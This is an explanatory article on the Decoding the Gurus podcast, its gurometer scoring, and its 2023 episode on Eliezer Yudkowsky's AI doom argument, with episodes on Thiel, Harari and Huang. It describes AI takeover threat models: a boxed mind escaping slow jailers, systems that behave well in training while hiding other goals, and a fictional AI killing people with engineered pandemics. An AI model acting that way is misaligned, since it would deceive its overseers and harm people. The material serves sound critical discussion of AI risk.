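# Decoding the Gurus on Eliezer Yudkowsky and AI doom

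## The podcast and how its gurometer works

Decoding the Gurus is a podcast about public intellectuals and how they attract and keep an audience. The hosts are Christopher Kavanagh, an anthropologist from Northern Ireland who lives in Japan, and Matthew Browne, an Australian psychologist. They began in September 2020 with an episode on the brothers Eric and Bret Weinstein, two American commentators with scientific training, and have since made hundreds more. Their subjects range from wellness influencers to political streamers. In June 2023 they spent more than three hours on Eliezer Yudkowsky.

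Yudkowsky is an American writer on AI who argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, it will almost certainly kill everyone. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability at almost all mental tasks. His main reason is that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Researchers call such dangers existential risks, meaning risks that could drive humanity extinct or permanently ruin its future. Yudkowsky's view is often called "AI doom".

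Whether Yudkowsky behaves like a guru and whether Yudkowsky is right are separate questions. The hosts' scoring method, the gurometer, deals with behaviour.

### The hosts and their method

Kavanagh is an associate professor of psychology at Rikkyo University in Japan and a researcher at Oxford, where he studies religious belief and collective ritual. In Clearer Thinking's *The seductiveness of secular gurus* (2026), an interview with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg, he traced the show to his interest in the British sceptics' movement, whose members investigate psychics and alternative medicine. Later the press began to profile the "intellectual dark web", a loose group of commentators, including the psychologist Jordan Peterson, who saw themselves as exiles from the mainstream. Kavanagh recognised in them the habits of faith healers and conspiracy theorists, though they talked about psychology,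 economics and history. He had some sympathy with their complaints about groupthink in universities.

Browne is a professor at Central Queensland University who studies gambling addiction and delusional reasoning. He previously worked in AI, and the podcast covered that part of his career in December 2021. He told Sheffield (2022), in *Low quality pundits are getting insanely rich telling people what they want*, that the two men met online and planned to write something academic about the people they were watching, drawing on research into cults and conspiracy theories. They had not yet organized their thoughts, so they recorded themselves talking instead.

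The usual episode is a "decoding", in which the hosts play clips from one or two talks or interviews by the same person and stop to discuss the arguments and rhetoric. They limit the material because, as Browne put it, nonsense takes longer to debunk than to produce. He also described the standard for a favorable verdict as low. A speaker need not share the hosts' politics or think especially deeply, and only has to avoid misleading rhetorical tricks. Anyone they cover has a right to reply on the show. By April 2026 Kavanagh could name five people who had done so: Sam Harris, the streamer Destiny, Jimmy Dore, Robert Wright and Chris Williamson.

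Browne gave Sheffield an example of what a decoding can reveal. Bret Weinstein and a supporter, Alexandros Marinos, had found many faults with a clinical trial in which the drug ivermectin failed to help COVID patients. Weinstein complained that the trial was "underpowered". According to Browne, Weinstein thought this meant that the doctors had given too little of the drug. An underpowered study is one with too few participants to detect an effect reliably. A listener without training in statistics would have heard only a calm, professorial voice. The hosts could catch the mistake because statistics is part of their own work, which is not true of every subject their guests and gurus raise. Browne also conceded that the hosts' own worldview influences them when they have to judge whether a claim is true.

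### What the hosts mean by a secular guru

Kavanagh told Greenberg that "guru" in its original Sanskrit use refers to someone who has mastered a special field, and people still speak of a "stats guru" in roughly that sense. The hosts instead use the word for a charismatic person who offers very broad insights, often an entire worldview, and presents them as the product of unusual personal gifts. A secular guru appeals to history, psychology or science for authority, while a traditional guru would appeal to mystical or supernatural knowledge. Browne told Sheffield that they chose the word for the parallel with religious groups.

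A month after the Yudkowsky episode they recorded a ninety-minute tutorial, Decoding the Gurus' *The Science and the Art of Gurometry* (2023). They meant it, half in jest, for casual listeners who weren't sure what the term meant and might otherwise post ill-informed comments on Twitter or Reddit.

Older written notes on the gurometer define a guru more bluntly, as "someone who spouts pseudo-profound bullshit", where bullshit means speech that persuades without regard for the truth. Petrovič (2022) quotes the notes at length in *Nara's Commentary on the Gurometer* and responds to them as a former cult member, assuming that Kavanagh and Browne wrote them. By the notes' definition, nobody could be both a guru and a reliable source. Kavanagh's 2026 definition describes a role that a person plays, so in principle a guru's information could be good or bad. In practice, he doubts that anyone could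 show all the traits and still be a good guru.

### The eleven items

The hosts introduced the gurometer with ten items in Decoding the Gurus' *Calibrating the Gurometer* (2021), and Browne still counted ten in May 2022. It had eleven by January 2025, when the hosts scored the political blogger Curtis Yarvin. Each item is written in the table as a short test.

| Item | The speaker… |
|---|---|
| Galaxy-brainness | claims deep insight across many unrelated fields |
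| Cultishness | flatters followers and shuts out critics |
| Anti-establishmentarianism | treats institutions, mainstream media and expert consensus as always wrong or blinkered |
| Grievance-mongering | dwells on wrongs done to the speaker or the followers |
| Self-aggrandisement | has an inflated idea of his or her own importance |
| Cassandra complex | poses as an unheeded prophet of disaster |
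| Revolutionary theories | claims a discovery that would overturn a discipline |
| Pseudo-profound bullshit | says things that sound deep and turn out trivial or meaningless |
| Conspiracy-mongering | explains events by the secret plans of powerful people |
| Excessive profiteering | exploits followers for money beyond what is normal online |
| Moral grandstanding | makes a display of superior moral motives |

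Galaxy-brainness is the trait easiest to mistake for a virtue. Browne's standard example is Deepak Chopra, the alternative-medicine author, who links quantum mechanics with consciousness. Kavanagh acknowledged that real polymaths exist, but said that responsible ones qualify how confident they are. They may speculate about physics, chemistry or AI, he said, but they don't usually combine that speculation with politics, finance and history into a single system for understanding everything.

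Cultishness concerns the people around the speaker. The notes Petrovič quotes include an "emperor's new clothes" manoeuvre, in which the guru says that only the more perceptive listeners will grasp the next idea, so anyone who objects appears to be admitting that they didn't understand it.

Anti-establishmentarianism makes commercial sense for a guru. If a speaker merely agrees with the expert consensus, listeners may as well go to the experts, so the guru gains whenever people lose trust in universities or doctors. Kavanagh does not count all criticism of institutions against a speaker, and he thinks many complaints about peer review and publication bias are fair. He objects when a guru treats a fault in mainstream science as support for the guru's own theory.

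Several of the gurometer's items tend to occur together, as with Eric Weinstein. He claims that his theory, Geometric Unity, is a great advance in physics, but physicists have largely ignored it. He has also coined the terms "Distributed Idea Suppression Complex" and "Gated Institutional Narrative" for the forces that, in his view, keep new ideas out. Browne observed that Weinstein can use these terms to explain why he lacks recognition and to dismiss any critic in advance. One habit of thought can therefore raise a person's scores for grievance, revolutionary theories, conspiracy and hostility to the establishment.

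Self-aggrandisement varies more among gurus. Kavanagh finds narcissism in nearly every type of guru, but notes that left-wing audiences dislike open boasting, so gurus on the left may make a show of humility instead.

He compared pseudo-profound bullshit to the technical chatter in *Star Trek*. A speaker's references may be accurate, but they decorate the argument without adding to it. If the audience is lost, the speaker may advise them to replay the conversation and take notes, as though the confusion were their fault.

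Making money counts against a guru only when it is excessive. Kavanagh does not object to a page on Patreon, a site for monthly payments from supporters, since having one is now normal in online publishing (the hosts have one). He thinks most gurus take years of time and attention from their followers rather than money. On moral display, he described gurus who present their motives as the purest, and mentioned how often Peterson weeps over the young men in his audience.

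The Cassandra complex is the gurometer item most relevant to AI doom. In Greek myth, Cassandra foretold the fall of Troy and nobody believed her. Browne had in mind people who tell followers that vaccines will kill them all and that only those who listen now will escape. He argued that fear holds attention far better than a dispassionate talk on an abstract subject. The name is awkward because Cassandra was right. Anyone who warns of catastrophe and complains that no one is listening fits the item, whether or not the catastrophe comes.

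### How the scoring works

The hosts go through the list in order, discuss how far the person fits each item, and score it. They then add up the scores, which The Strenuous Life Podcast's *Ten Guru Warning Signs with Dr Dr Chris Kavanagh* jokingly calls "advanced mathematics (simple addition)". Next they do a quick-fire round of bonus points and, in some episodes, such as Decoding the Gurus' *Iain McGilchrist Gurometer*, give a yes-or-no verdict on whether the person is a guru at all. The yes-or-no question is Browne's own, and the notes for Decoding the Gurus' *Gurometer* (2026), on the spiritual teacher Teal Swan and the business commentator Scott Galloway, tease him for being puzzled by it. With Decoding the Gurus' *Lex and Haidt* (2022), the hosts linked to a form where anyone could enter scores and to a page of collected results.

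Adding up the items gives each the same weight and obscures which items scored high. Suppose, for illustration, that each item were scored from 1 to 5. A speaker with 5 on five items and 1 on the other six would total 31, and so would a speaker with 3 on nine items and 2 on the other two. The item scores are more informative than the sum because they show that the first speaker has several extreme traits while the second has a moderate amount of everything.

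Browne called the gurometer tongue-in-cheek and "really just a list of themes". It isn't a validated psychological scale, and the hosts don't claim it is. In Decoding the Gurus' *Malone & McCullough* (2022), which rated two doctors from Joe Rogan's podcast, the possible grades were wannabe, mid-tier and high level.

### An example: Naomi Klein

The hosts have used the same list to rate people as different as Yudkowsky, the investor Peter Thiel and Naomi Klein, the Canadian writer and critic of capitalism. Decoding the Gurus covered Klein's *Doppelganger* on 15 March 2025 and rated her eight days later in its *Gurometer* (2025).

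Listeners had reacted strongly to the decoding, and the hosts spent most of the first half-hour on that reaction. They talked about the limits of the podcast format and about reading the book. They spent almost nine minutes on whether they apply the same standards to everyone, and another four and a half on how to evaluate arguments independently of their conclusions. That last topic matters for a writer like Klein, whose politics many listeners are likely to share, because a sympathetic audience is the least likely to notice a bad argument for a sound conclusion.

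The scoring took 26 minutes:

| Item | Time spent |
|---|---|
| Galaxy-brainness | 2 min 4 s |
| Cultishness | 1 min 59 s |
| Anti-establishmentarianism | 4 min 10 s |
| Grievance-mongering | 43 s |
| Self-aggrandisement | 2 min 34 s |
| Cassandra complex | 2 min 37 s |
| Revolutionary theories | 2 min 47 s |
| Pseudo-profound bullshit | 2 min 32 s |
| Conspiracy-mongering | 4 min 32 s |
| Excessive profiteering | 51 s |
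| Moral grandstanding | 1 min 16 s |

The final scores came at 56 minutes, in the part of the episode for paying subscribers, and the bonus points just before 59. The time spent on each category shows how much there was to discuss, not how high the mark was, since an obvious yes takes no longer than an obvious no. Conspiracy and anti-establishmentarianism understandably took longest. Klein has made a career of criticising corporations and governments, yet on climate change she sides with the scientific consensus. Her book *The Shock Doctrine* argues that politicians and businesses use crises to push through free-market policies. A scorer has to give a number even though whether this is ordinary political analysis or the beginning of a conspiracy theory depends on how much secret coordination a reader thinks she alleges.

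### What a high total means

Kavanagh emphasizes the combination of traits. Some of them do no harm alone, and good science communicators also speak well and tell stories. But he called the whole set "a toxic package", and he thinks a person who has it is unlikely to be giving good information. A high total is therefore a reason to be cautious about a source. This helps people who cannot check a clinical trial for themselves, and Browne told Sheffield that much of good information literacy comes down to deciding whom to trust.

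Kavanagh believes that most of the people the show covers are sincere and that gurus who knowingly lie about everything are much rarer, so a gurometer rating is not an accusation of fraud. He wants audiences to listen critically, including to mainstream institutions, and generally does not want anyone banned from the internet.

A gurometer total also doesn't show whether a particular claim is true. Kavanagh described Peterson as mixing well-supported findings from psychology with his own speculative interpretations, and a high score for Peterson wouldn't make those findings any less well supported. A low score is equally weak evidence that someone is right, because a speaker who makes a false claim modestly and plainly can still score low. Prestige isn't a reliable guide either. Greenberg brought up Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and later promoted vitamin C as a cure for almost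 anything. Kavanagh agreed that Pauling was a good example and saw no contradiction, because a scientist who stops following the evidence will start getting things wrong.

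## The 2023 episode on Eliezer Yudkowsky

"Eliezer Yudkowksy: AI is going to kill us all", whose title misspells his name, came out on 10 June 2023 and lasts three hours and 21 minutes. Kavanagh and Browne play clips from Yudkowsky's long interview that spring with Lex Fridman, an AI researcher and podcaster they had covered on the show a year earlier. When the episode came out, ChatGPT had been public for about six months, and Yudkowsky had gained a large audience after two decades of warning about AI.

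In the show notes, reproduced in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of Decoding the Gurus*, the hosts introduce Yudkowsky as a fedora-wearing autodidact who founded an AI institute and writes Harry Potter fan fiction. They add that being eccentric "doesn't mean he's wrong", and that some prominent AI engineers say similar things in less florid terms. They spend most of the remaining notes asking whether it is already too late, whether we should be bombing data centres, or whether some people are taking science fiction too seriously. They promise to discuss these questions but don't promise answers, and the notes contain neither a verdict nor a gurometer score. The hosts score people in separate episodes, and in Decoding the Gurus' *Episode 111* they told listeners that the scoring episodes for all their previous gurus were on Patreon.

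According to a listener who was partway through the episode, the hosts considered it a red flag that Yudkowsky listed a variety of fields in which he claimed expertise, and they pointed to behaviour that fits the Cassandra complex.

### The human in the box

The notes open with a thought experiment from the interview. Yudkowsky asked Fridman to imagine being a human who exists as computer code, shut in a box inside an alien civilisation. The human can make copies and cannot die, and the aliens think a thousand times more slowly. The aliens also run facilities where they bop little aliens on the head, which the human dislikes. The question is what the human does.

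Because of the difference in speed, one hour for the aliens gives the human a thousand hours to think, or about 42 days. If the human makes a hundred copies, together they can do more than eleven years of thinking while the aliens hold a one-hour meeting.

Yudkowsky wanted to convey what conflict with something smarter than you means. People find it hard to picture a mind better than their own, so he put Fridman in the AI's place and made the jailers slow. Anyone who can think of a way out of the box should expect a superintelligence to find one too. Yudkowsky had described a related situation in *That Alien Message*, a story about how much clever and patient thinkers can extract from very little data. In it, people on Earth receive a signal from the stars as a pattern of bright and dim flashes. The second 32 flashes match the first 32 in all but seven places, and after 96 flashes people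 already know that the pattern is too repetitive to be an efficient code.

According to the hosts, the thought experiment about the boxed human confused Fridman. They joke in the notes that the answer is clearly "YOU KILL THEM ALL!", which goes somewhat against Fridman's "philosophy of love, love, and more love". They also call the experiment "not-so-subtle", and it does push the listener towards a conclusion. Speed and copying let the human defeat the aliens, but the wish to defeat them comes from the head-bopping, which Yudkowsky simply put in. Even then, a human who wanted to close the facilities might try persuasion first. Killing everyone makes sense only if the aliens would otherwise resist or switch off the box.

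One commenter on the interview liked the analogy as an illustration of a large gap in intelligence but objected that it tacitly assumes the AI is alien to us. Today's chatbots learned from human writing, so they may be less foreign to people than the boxed human is to the aliens. Yudkowsky's answer depends on how companies build AI, which the thought experiment doesn't cover.

### Yudkowsky's case for doom

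*Archive for July, 2023* (Aaronson, 2023) includes a podcast roundtable in which Yudkowsky gave a short version of the case to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the psychologist Gary Marcus. AI companies train a system by adjusting an enormous collection of numbers until it performs well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. Yudkowsky said that nobody can decode the result, so a company can make a system more capable without understanding how it works. He argued that if this continues, people will end up with something smarter than humanity whose preferences they could not shape.

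Yudkowsky thinks a very intelligent system would understand what its makers wanted, but he doubts that it would care. He explains the difference with evolution. Natural selection shaped humans to leave as many surviving children as possible. People now understand this and use contraception anyway, because selection gave them desires that only roughly tracked its "purpose". Training may likewise produce a system that behaves well in training but wants something else.

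The next step in the argument is that almost anything else the system might want would be bad for us, even if it didn't hate anyone. More energy and materials would probably help it get more of whatever it wants, and humans use both. Humans might also switch it off or build a rival. Yudkowsky told the roundtable that people probably end up dead if something much smarter "does not care about you one way or the other".

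Finally, Yudkowsky argued that there is only one chance. *A Transcription of the TED Talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* records him saying that a clever idea that worked on earlier systems can fail when the AI becomes smarter than its makers. Engineers usually learn from such failures, but nobody would survive this one, so humanity has to solve an unprecedented problem on "the first critical try". He didn't think a six-month pause would be nearly enough.

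In 2025 he and Nate Soares made the argument in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which grew out of the institute Yudkowsky founded, and previously worked at Microsoft and Google, according to Clearer Thinking. They want governments to make sure that no one builds superhuman AI, the "it" of the title.

The conclusion depends on all of these steps. A critic can accept that companies don't understand their systems and still think that training makes the systems care about people enough not to kill everyone. Another might agree that the systems will have the wrong goals but expect the problems to appear gradually, with time to fix them.

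### The prophet and the science fiction

The hosts ask in the notes whether Yudkowsky is right to combine "the energies of Chicken Little and the legendary Cassandra". It's a good joke because Cassandra, unlike Chicken Little, was right. It also reflects a reasonable suspicion, since many people have predicted the end of the world and all of them so far have been wrong. That history justifies asking for unusually good evidence from the next person who predicts it, but it can't show that the next person is wrong, particularly when the danger is a new technology.

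Yudkowsky also fits the Cassandra item less well than Browne's usual examples, who promise that those who listen now will escape. Yudkowsky doesn't offer his followers an escape, and he said in his TED talk that he had no realistic plan. A commenter in *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*, a discussion of the Fridman interview on the website LessWrong, took this kind of pessimism as a sign of sincerity, because nobody will be around to praise Yudkowsky if he is right, and it will arguably be obvious if he is wrong. Another commenter doubted that anyone could prove him wrong in his lifetime. He does get attention and status in the meantime, and sincere people can also be mistaken.

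The hosts' complaint about expertise is harder to answer. AI risk does involve computer science, economics and evolutionary biology, and somebody has to connect them. But a list of fields doesn't help a listener judge whether Yudkowsky has understood any of them. He would do better to show the reasoning and let specialists check each part. Even a sympathetic commenter on LessWrong thought his delivery suffered because he assumed too much prior knowledge, which makes his reasoning harder to check.

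The notes also mention scenarios in which chatbots turn the atmosphere into acid and fold people up into microscopic paperclips. The 2025 book has a three-chapter story about an AI called Sable, which reduces the human population with a series of engineered pandemics. New Statesman (2025) called these the best chapters and described the book as being as much science fiction as polemic. In the reviewer's view, science fiction is a way of criticising the present and never really of predicting the future.

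Yudkowsky's usual reply is that you can predict losing to a chess grandmaster without predicting the moves. The Sable story is one example of how humanity could lose, and if its pandemics turn out to be impractical, a superintelligence might find another method. This is a fair point, but it makes the argument difficult to test, because refuting one scenario doesn't rule out the others. A story can also feel more likely as it gains detail, even though each detail gives it another way to be false.

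The question about bombing data centres refers to an article Yudkowsky published in *Time* in March 2023. He called for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. He was describing how states might enforce a treaty, though the remark sounds like a call to violence when quoted alone. States have always backed some agreements with the threat of force. Whether such a treaty would be worth the risk of war depends heavily on how likely doom is.

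### Garfinkel's review of the forecasts

The hosts summarise Yudkowsky's position as the claim that AI will "undoubtedly" kill us all unless we pull the plug now. This certainty separates him from many other people who worry about AI. Suppose someone gives each of four steps in his argument an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are. The chance that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent, which is terrifying but far from "undoubtedly". Yudkowsky has objected to this kind of arithmetic because a sceptic can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and underrating each. He would put every step close to 100 percent, so it matters whether he has been right when he felt this sure before.

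Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, looked at that record a year before the episode. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, argued that people should not defer to Yudkowsky on the probability of doom more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. Two of his examples are plain misses:

- In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology "no later than 2010" and thought that it would lead to human extinction by default. Garfinkel understands this to have been a large part of the reason for founding the institute, which at first meant to build a superintelligence in time to prevent it.
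- In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, and probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute also announced a programming language, Flare, which it said would solve problems that no other language realistically could.

The third example is a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement that finds a few deep insights and writes an AI able to reprogram itself. It would need little computing power. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, and by 2022 both had clearly been central to progress. At one point they discussed economic output growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week, meaning that it would multiply by 1 followed by twenty zeros. Yudkowsky said this didn't sound right except at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology. Garfinkel thought the prediction extreme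 even with that qualification. (Hanson did not come out of the debate spotless either. He had praised Cyc, an attempt to build AI by hand-coding knowledge, which now looks like a dead end.)

Garfinkel also disputed some of the arguments for doom. Yudkowsky recalls putting the risk at around 50 percent in the early 2010s, when the case relied heavily on AI improving very suddenly. Many researchers later gave up that assumption. In 2016 Yudkowsky relied on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose preferences are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising a single score, called utility. He took this as a reason to expect advanced AI to pursue goals single-mindedly. The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that one can describe any behaviour as maximising some score, so the theorem is little help in predicting what an AI will do. Garfinkel agreed with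 Shah but wasn't sure how many alignment researchers did.

These forecasts show a habit of being dramatic and too sure, but Garfinkel said that he had picked bad predictions, that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better, and that there was about an even chance he would want to correct something. He later explained that he had come across the material while reading old papers and mailing lists on the history of the field, and had found the record worse than he'd realised. In further reflections, he said that in a second version he would either defend his advice about deference more explicitly or drop it.

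The first commenter under the review, the AI researcher Richard Ngo, thought the advice was wrong. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but said Yudkowsky had come up with many of the important ideas before anyone else, and that for someone working in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". People who avoid big claims leave no embarrassing ones to quote. Ngo suggested discounting Yudkowsky's confidence but still giving his general view a lot of weight.

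Another commenter replied that the exact number matters to people deciding how to spend money. If AI has a 99.99 percent chance of killing everyone, then work to stop a pandemic from causing extinction matters in only one future out of 10,000. If the chance is below 50 percent, the same work keeps more than half its value. I think both sides have a point because they are answering different questions. Yudkowsky is good at identifying which dangers deserve study, but he is a poor guide to how probable they are.

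Garfinkel himself estimated a low-to-mid single-digit percentage chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century, which he called "still extremely high". Somebody could accept every criticism in the review and still consider AI one of the most dangerous things people have tried to build.

### The objections about AI itself

Marcus gave the most direct answer to Yudkowsky at the roundtable that Aaronson posted. He didn't think extinction was particularly likely, but he expected that machines might cause mayhem because nobody knows how to make them do what we want. He therefore accepted much of the first half of Yudkowsky's argument but rejected its conclusion, because humans live all over the world and would fight back, so killing everyone is much harder than causing a disaster. Yudkowsky would say that this underrates an opponent far smarter than we are. Nobody had built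 such a machine, so neither could point to an example.

In a later episode, the hosts discussed Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who dislikes talk of software as little human minds. According to the episode's notes on Moon FM, Kavanagh became increasingly sympathetic to Huang. Browne was not reassured by the idea that engineers know what they are making, because he thought understanding the components was rather different from knowing what the whole system will do. That view is close to Yudkowsky's starting point, though one can hold it without expecting extinction.

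A more serious complaint is that Yudkowsky has little evidence. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticised the book for offering almost no empirical support. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu work at Mechanize, an AI company, and begin by saying critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer. A reader who defended the book replied that a logical argument about the future can be sound without an experiment. That is true, but its premises still have to be checked, and the premise that training gives an AI the wrong goals is a claim about how real systems behave.

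The hosts also ask in their notes whether AI is already smarter than us and "lulling us into a false sense of security". The worry follows from Yudkowsky's argument, though the question reads as a joke. A system that behaved well in training but had different goals would look much like a safe one until it had the power to act. Someone who takes this possibility seriously can no longer count good behaviour as strong evidence of safety, which makes the argument even harder to test.

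The hosts' remaining question is whether we really have only one chance. An optimist would expect weaker systems to fail first, in ways people can survive and learn from. Yudkowsky replies that lessons from weak systems may not hold for a strong one. Much depends on how quickly AI improves. Engineers would have little time to learn anything if it went from harmless to overwhelming in a few weeks, but if that took years, they would get many chances to find out which of their methods stop working. The researchers who, by Garfinkel's account, no longer expect a very sudden jump have some reason to hope for gradual progress, though even that ends with a system nobody has tested before.

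## Episodes on other people who make large claims about technology

Yudkowsky wants governments to enforce a worldwide halt to the most dangerous AI work. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the defence software company Palantir, thinks a world government able to do that could be as dangerous as AI. Thiel was an early funder of Yudkowsky's institute, according to the LessWrong post *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*.

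Kavanagh and Browne covered Thiel on 4 February 2025 in *Peter Thiel*, a three-hour episode subtitled "The Techno-Apocalypse is Nigh". They analysed a two-part interview Thiel gave in October 2024 to Peter Robinson of the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University.

### Thiel's Antichrist

In Christian prophecy the Antichrist is a false saviour who deceives the world before Christ returns, and Armageddon is the final battle. In *Antichrist or Armageddon?*, Christensen recalls a Pentecostal or evangelical upbringing as full of sermons and charts on the subject. Thiel's version depends much less on God. In the first half of the interview, the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now?*, he drew on René Girard, a French literary scholar and religious thinker who taught at Stanford. Girard read the prophecies as predictions of what people will do to each other once their weapons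 are powerful enough. Until 1945 the world seemed too big for anyone to destroy. Thiel lists nuclear war, engineered viruses, environmental damage and weapons guided by AI among the things that might now destroy it.

Thiel then added a totalitarian world government to the list. He argued that people who fear extinction implicitly want someone to stop dangerous technology everywhere, that only a world state could do this, and that nobody could undo such a state once it existed. In his account, the Antichrist would bring this state about by promising peace and safety. *EA as Antichrist*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of Thiel's views, quotes him as saying that the Antichrist would probably present as "a great humanitarian" and an effective altruist. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, and many of them work on AI risk.

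The katechon is whatever holds back the end of the world. The word is Greek for "restrainer" and comes from the second letter to the Thessalonians in the New Testament, which never identifies it. Many early Christians thought it was the Roman Empire. A modern reader can identify it with almost any strong institution, and a power strong enough to prevent the end of the world might also be strong enough to rule the world. The hosts complained that Thiel interprets the katechon "with all the confidence of a medieval theologian".

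### Whether Thiel contradicts himself

The hosts call Thiel's position on progress confusing because he is "simultaneously lamenting stagnation while fearing we're racing too fast toward Armageddon". But the two views, as he presents them in the interview, are largely consistent.

Thiel argues that most, but not all, technology has stagnated. Robinson read out an earlier statement in which Thiel said there had been "a narrow cone of progress" around computers, the internet and perhaps AI, while millennials are not dramatically better off than their parents. A society can fail to build faster passenger planes and still build better killer drones. Robinson also took Thiel to be arguing that people saw what nuclear weapons could do and became wary of science in general, and that this fear helped to slow progress.

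Thiel therefore fears both unlimited technology, which may result in Armageddon, and a world state that stops technology, which results in the Antichrist. These fears are in tension, but it is not illogical to hold both. The second half of the interview, the Hoover Institution's *Part II*, deals with this tension.

Thiel has trouble choosing a side on AI. Asked about it, he said that he leans towards technology but that "the effective altruists are winning the argument" in Silicon Valley. He dismissed talk of a godlike intelligence as transhumanist nonsense and gave the example of a drone instead. An enemy can jam the drone's link to its human operator, so armies have a reason to let it decide for itself, and the United States and China may race to build such weapons. He evidently thinks the danger is real, but he also thinks the obvious remedy leads to tyranny, which leaves unclear what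 a government should do about the drones. According to *EA as Antichrist*, he also regards AI as the only promising way out of stagnation.

Thiel also moves too quickly from regulation to world government. Countries have limited the spread of nuclear weapons and phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer without forming a world government. AI might need more intrusive inspection, and Yudkowsky's proposal to back a treaty with air strikes is close to what Thiel fears, but there are still many options between no regulation and a world government. Thiel conceded that nobody can easily put probabilities on these risks, "because we only have one world", but he still ranked world government alongside nuclear war. Another reason his theory is hard to test is that almost any news fits it, since an arms race would suggest that Armageddon is approaching and a treaty would suggest that the Antichrist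 is.

### The rest of the Thiel decoding

The hosts say that Thiel connects historical dots "with pure vibes", and the transcript supports them. He remarked that engineers had named rockets after Saturn, who ate his own children, and Jupiter, who throws thunderbolts, and treated this as a strange return of myth among physicists. It's a pleasing observation, but the names of rockets are no evidence about the end of the world. (The Saturn rockets carried astronauts to the moon.)

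Thiel also argued that universities have become too specialised for anyone to see the whole. He illustrated this with Adam Smith's pin factory, which he placed in the 19th century with a hundred workers. Smith published the example in 1776, and his factory had ten. These errors don't undermine the point about specialisation, though a specialist would probably have caught them. Sweeping insight across many fields counts as a warning sign on the gurometer, whereas Thiel thinks its disappearance is a symptom of decline.

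The hosts use "Jetsons Fallacy" to mean Thiel's disappointment that the present looks more like *The Office* than *The Jetsons*, the 1960s cartoon about a family with a flying car. Old television is a poor standard for progress, but Thiel also asked whether life expectancy, incomes and the speed of travel are still rising as they used to, all of which economists can measure.

The hosts describe a "Fauci Bioweapon Paradox" about COVID, in which officials overreacted to the virus but were also secretly right to react because somebody had engineered it. The two claims are compatible if the officials feared a weapon and the disease turned out milder than they expected, but this explanation would still need evidence that the virus was engineered. In the first half of the interview, Thiel mentioned a virus "bioengineered in the Wuhan lab or something like this" and moved on.

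Robinson, who had opened by crediting Thiel's companies with all but inventing whole industries, didn't stop him. The hosts call this circle of deferential talkers the "Sensemaker Aristocracy" and blame it for turning technology investors into prophets. Know Your Enemy's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*, a podcast episode on Thiel's later lectures, connects his account of how the Antichrist takes power to his economic interests. Thiel invests in AI and military software and would lose from strict global regulation, which is a reason to check his argument carefully but doesn't prove it wrong.

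The episode scoring Thiel on the gurometer followed on 11 February 2025, but the show notes don't give his total. Judging by the interview, galaxy-brainness and the Cassandra complex fit him best, and his remarks on COVID would count towards conspiracy-mongering. Profiteering from followers fits him poorly, because he made his fortune from companies and doesn't need an audience to pay him.

### Yuval Noah Harari and Bryan Johnson

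The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari also writes about both ancient history and the future of humanity. *Sapiens*, the book that made him famous, covers the history of the species, and its sequel, *Homo Deus*, considers what people might do with the power to redesign themselves. The Decoding the Gurus episode *Yuval Noah Harari: Eat Bugs and Live Forever*, released on 5 April 2024, introduces him as an apparently ideal candidate for the gurometer because audiences go to him for big ideas and advice on avoiding catastrophe.

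The hosts spend much of the introduction on what other people think of Harari. Conspiracy theorists cast him as a globalist villain who wants everyone to eat insects and upload their minds. Some historians and philosophers consider him a shallow populariser who gets complex history wrong, and others object that he makes excuses for multinational companies. The hosts then ask whether he is a villain or "a mild-mannered academic" who promotes meditation, historical research and moderation. This framing makes the answer easy, but it leaves out the historians' complaint, which could be true of a mild-mannered academic too.

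The episode also discusses whether money is "real". Harari argues that money, companies and nations exist because enough people believe in them. This can sound like a revelation or a truism depending on how he puts it, so it is a good test for pseudo-profundity. People do rely on shared belief when they accept a banknote, but they can still use it to pay rent.

That episode wasn't promoted as a discussion of AI, but AI became Harari's main subject later in 2024, when he discussed it in the *Yuval Noah Harari* episode of The Jordan Harbinger Show. He describes AI as an agent rather than just a tool, meaning it can make decisions by itself. That claim is narrower than Yudkowsky's, because a system can act on its own without having goals that would endanger humanity.

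A shorter episode on 11 August 2024 covered Bryan Johnson, a technology entrepreneur who is trying to extend his life indefinitely. It examined Project Blueprint, his regime of supplements and lifestyle changes, and his "Don't Die" movement. Decoding the Gurus judged that he presents himself as a revolutionary while selling familiar ideas, supplements and expensive blueberries. Johnson's claims are easier to check than Thiel's or Harari's, because researchers can test a supplement against a placebo without waiting to see what happens to civilisation.

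### Jensen Huang and the case against doom

In October 2026 the hosts covered Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the company that makes most of the chips AI companies use. Three months earlier he had told Axios that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense" (*Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, 2026). He wanted the American government to stop letting "science fiction" influence its policy, and he warned that overreaction would slow the adoption of AI.

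In *Jensen Huang, Part 1*, a two-hour episode released on 28 October 2026, Kavanagh and Browne decoded Huang's interview with the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein. They admit they had expected "yet another bloviating tech CEO" and were ready to mock Huang, partly because of his friendship with Lex Fridman. They ended up calling him one of the less terrible technology billionaires.

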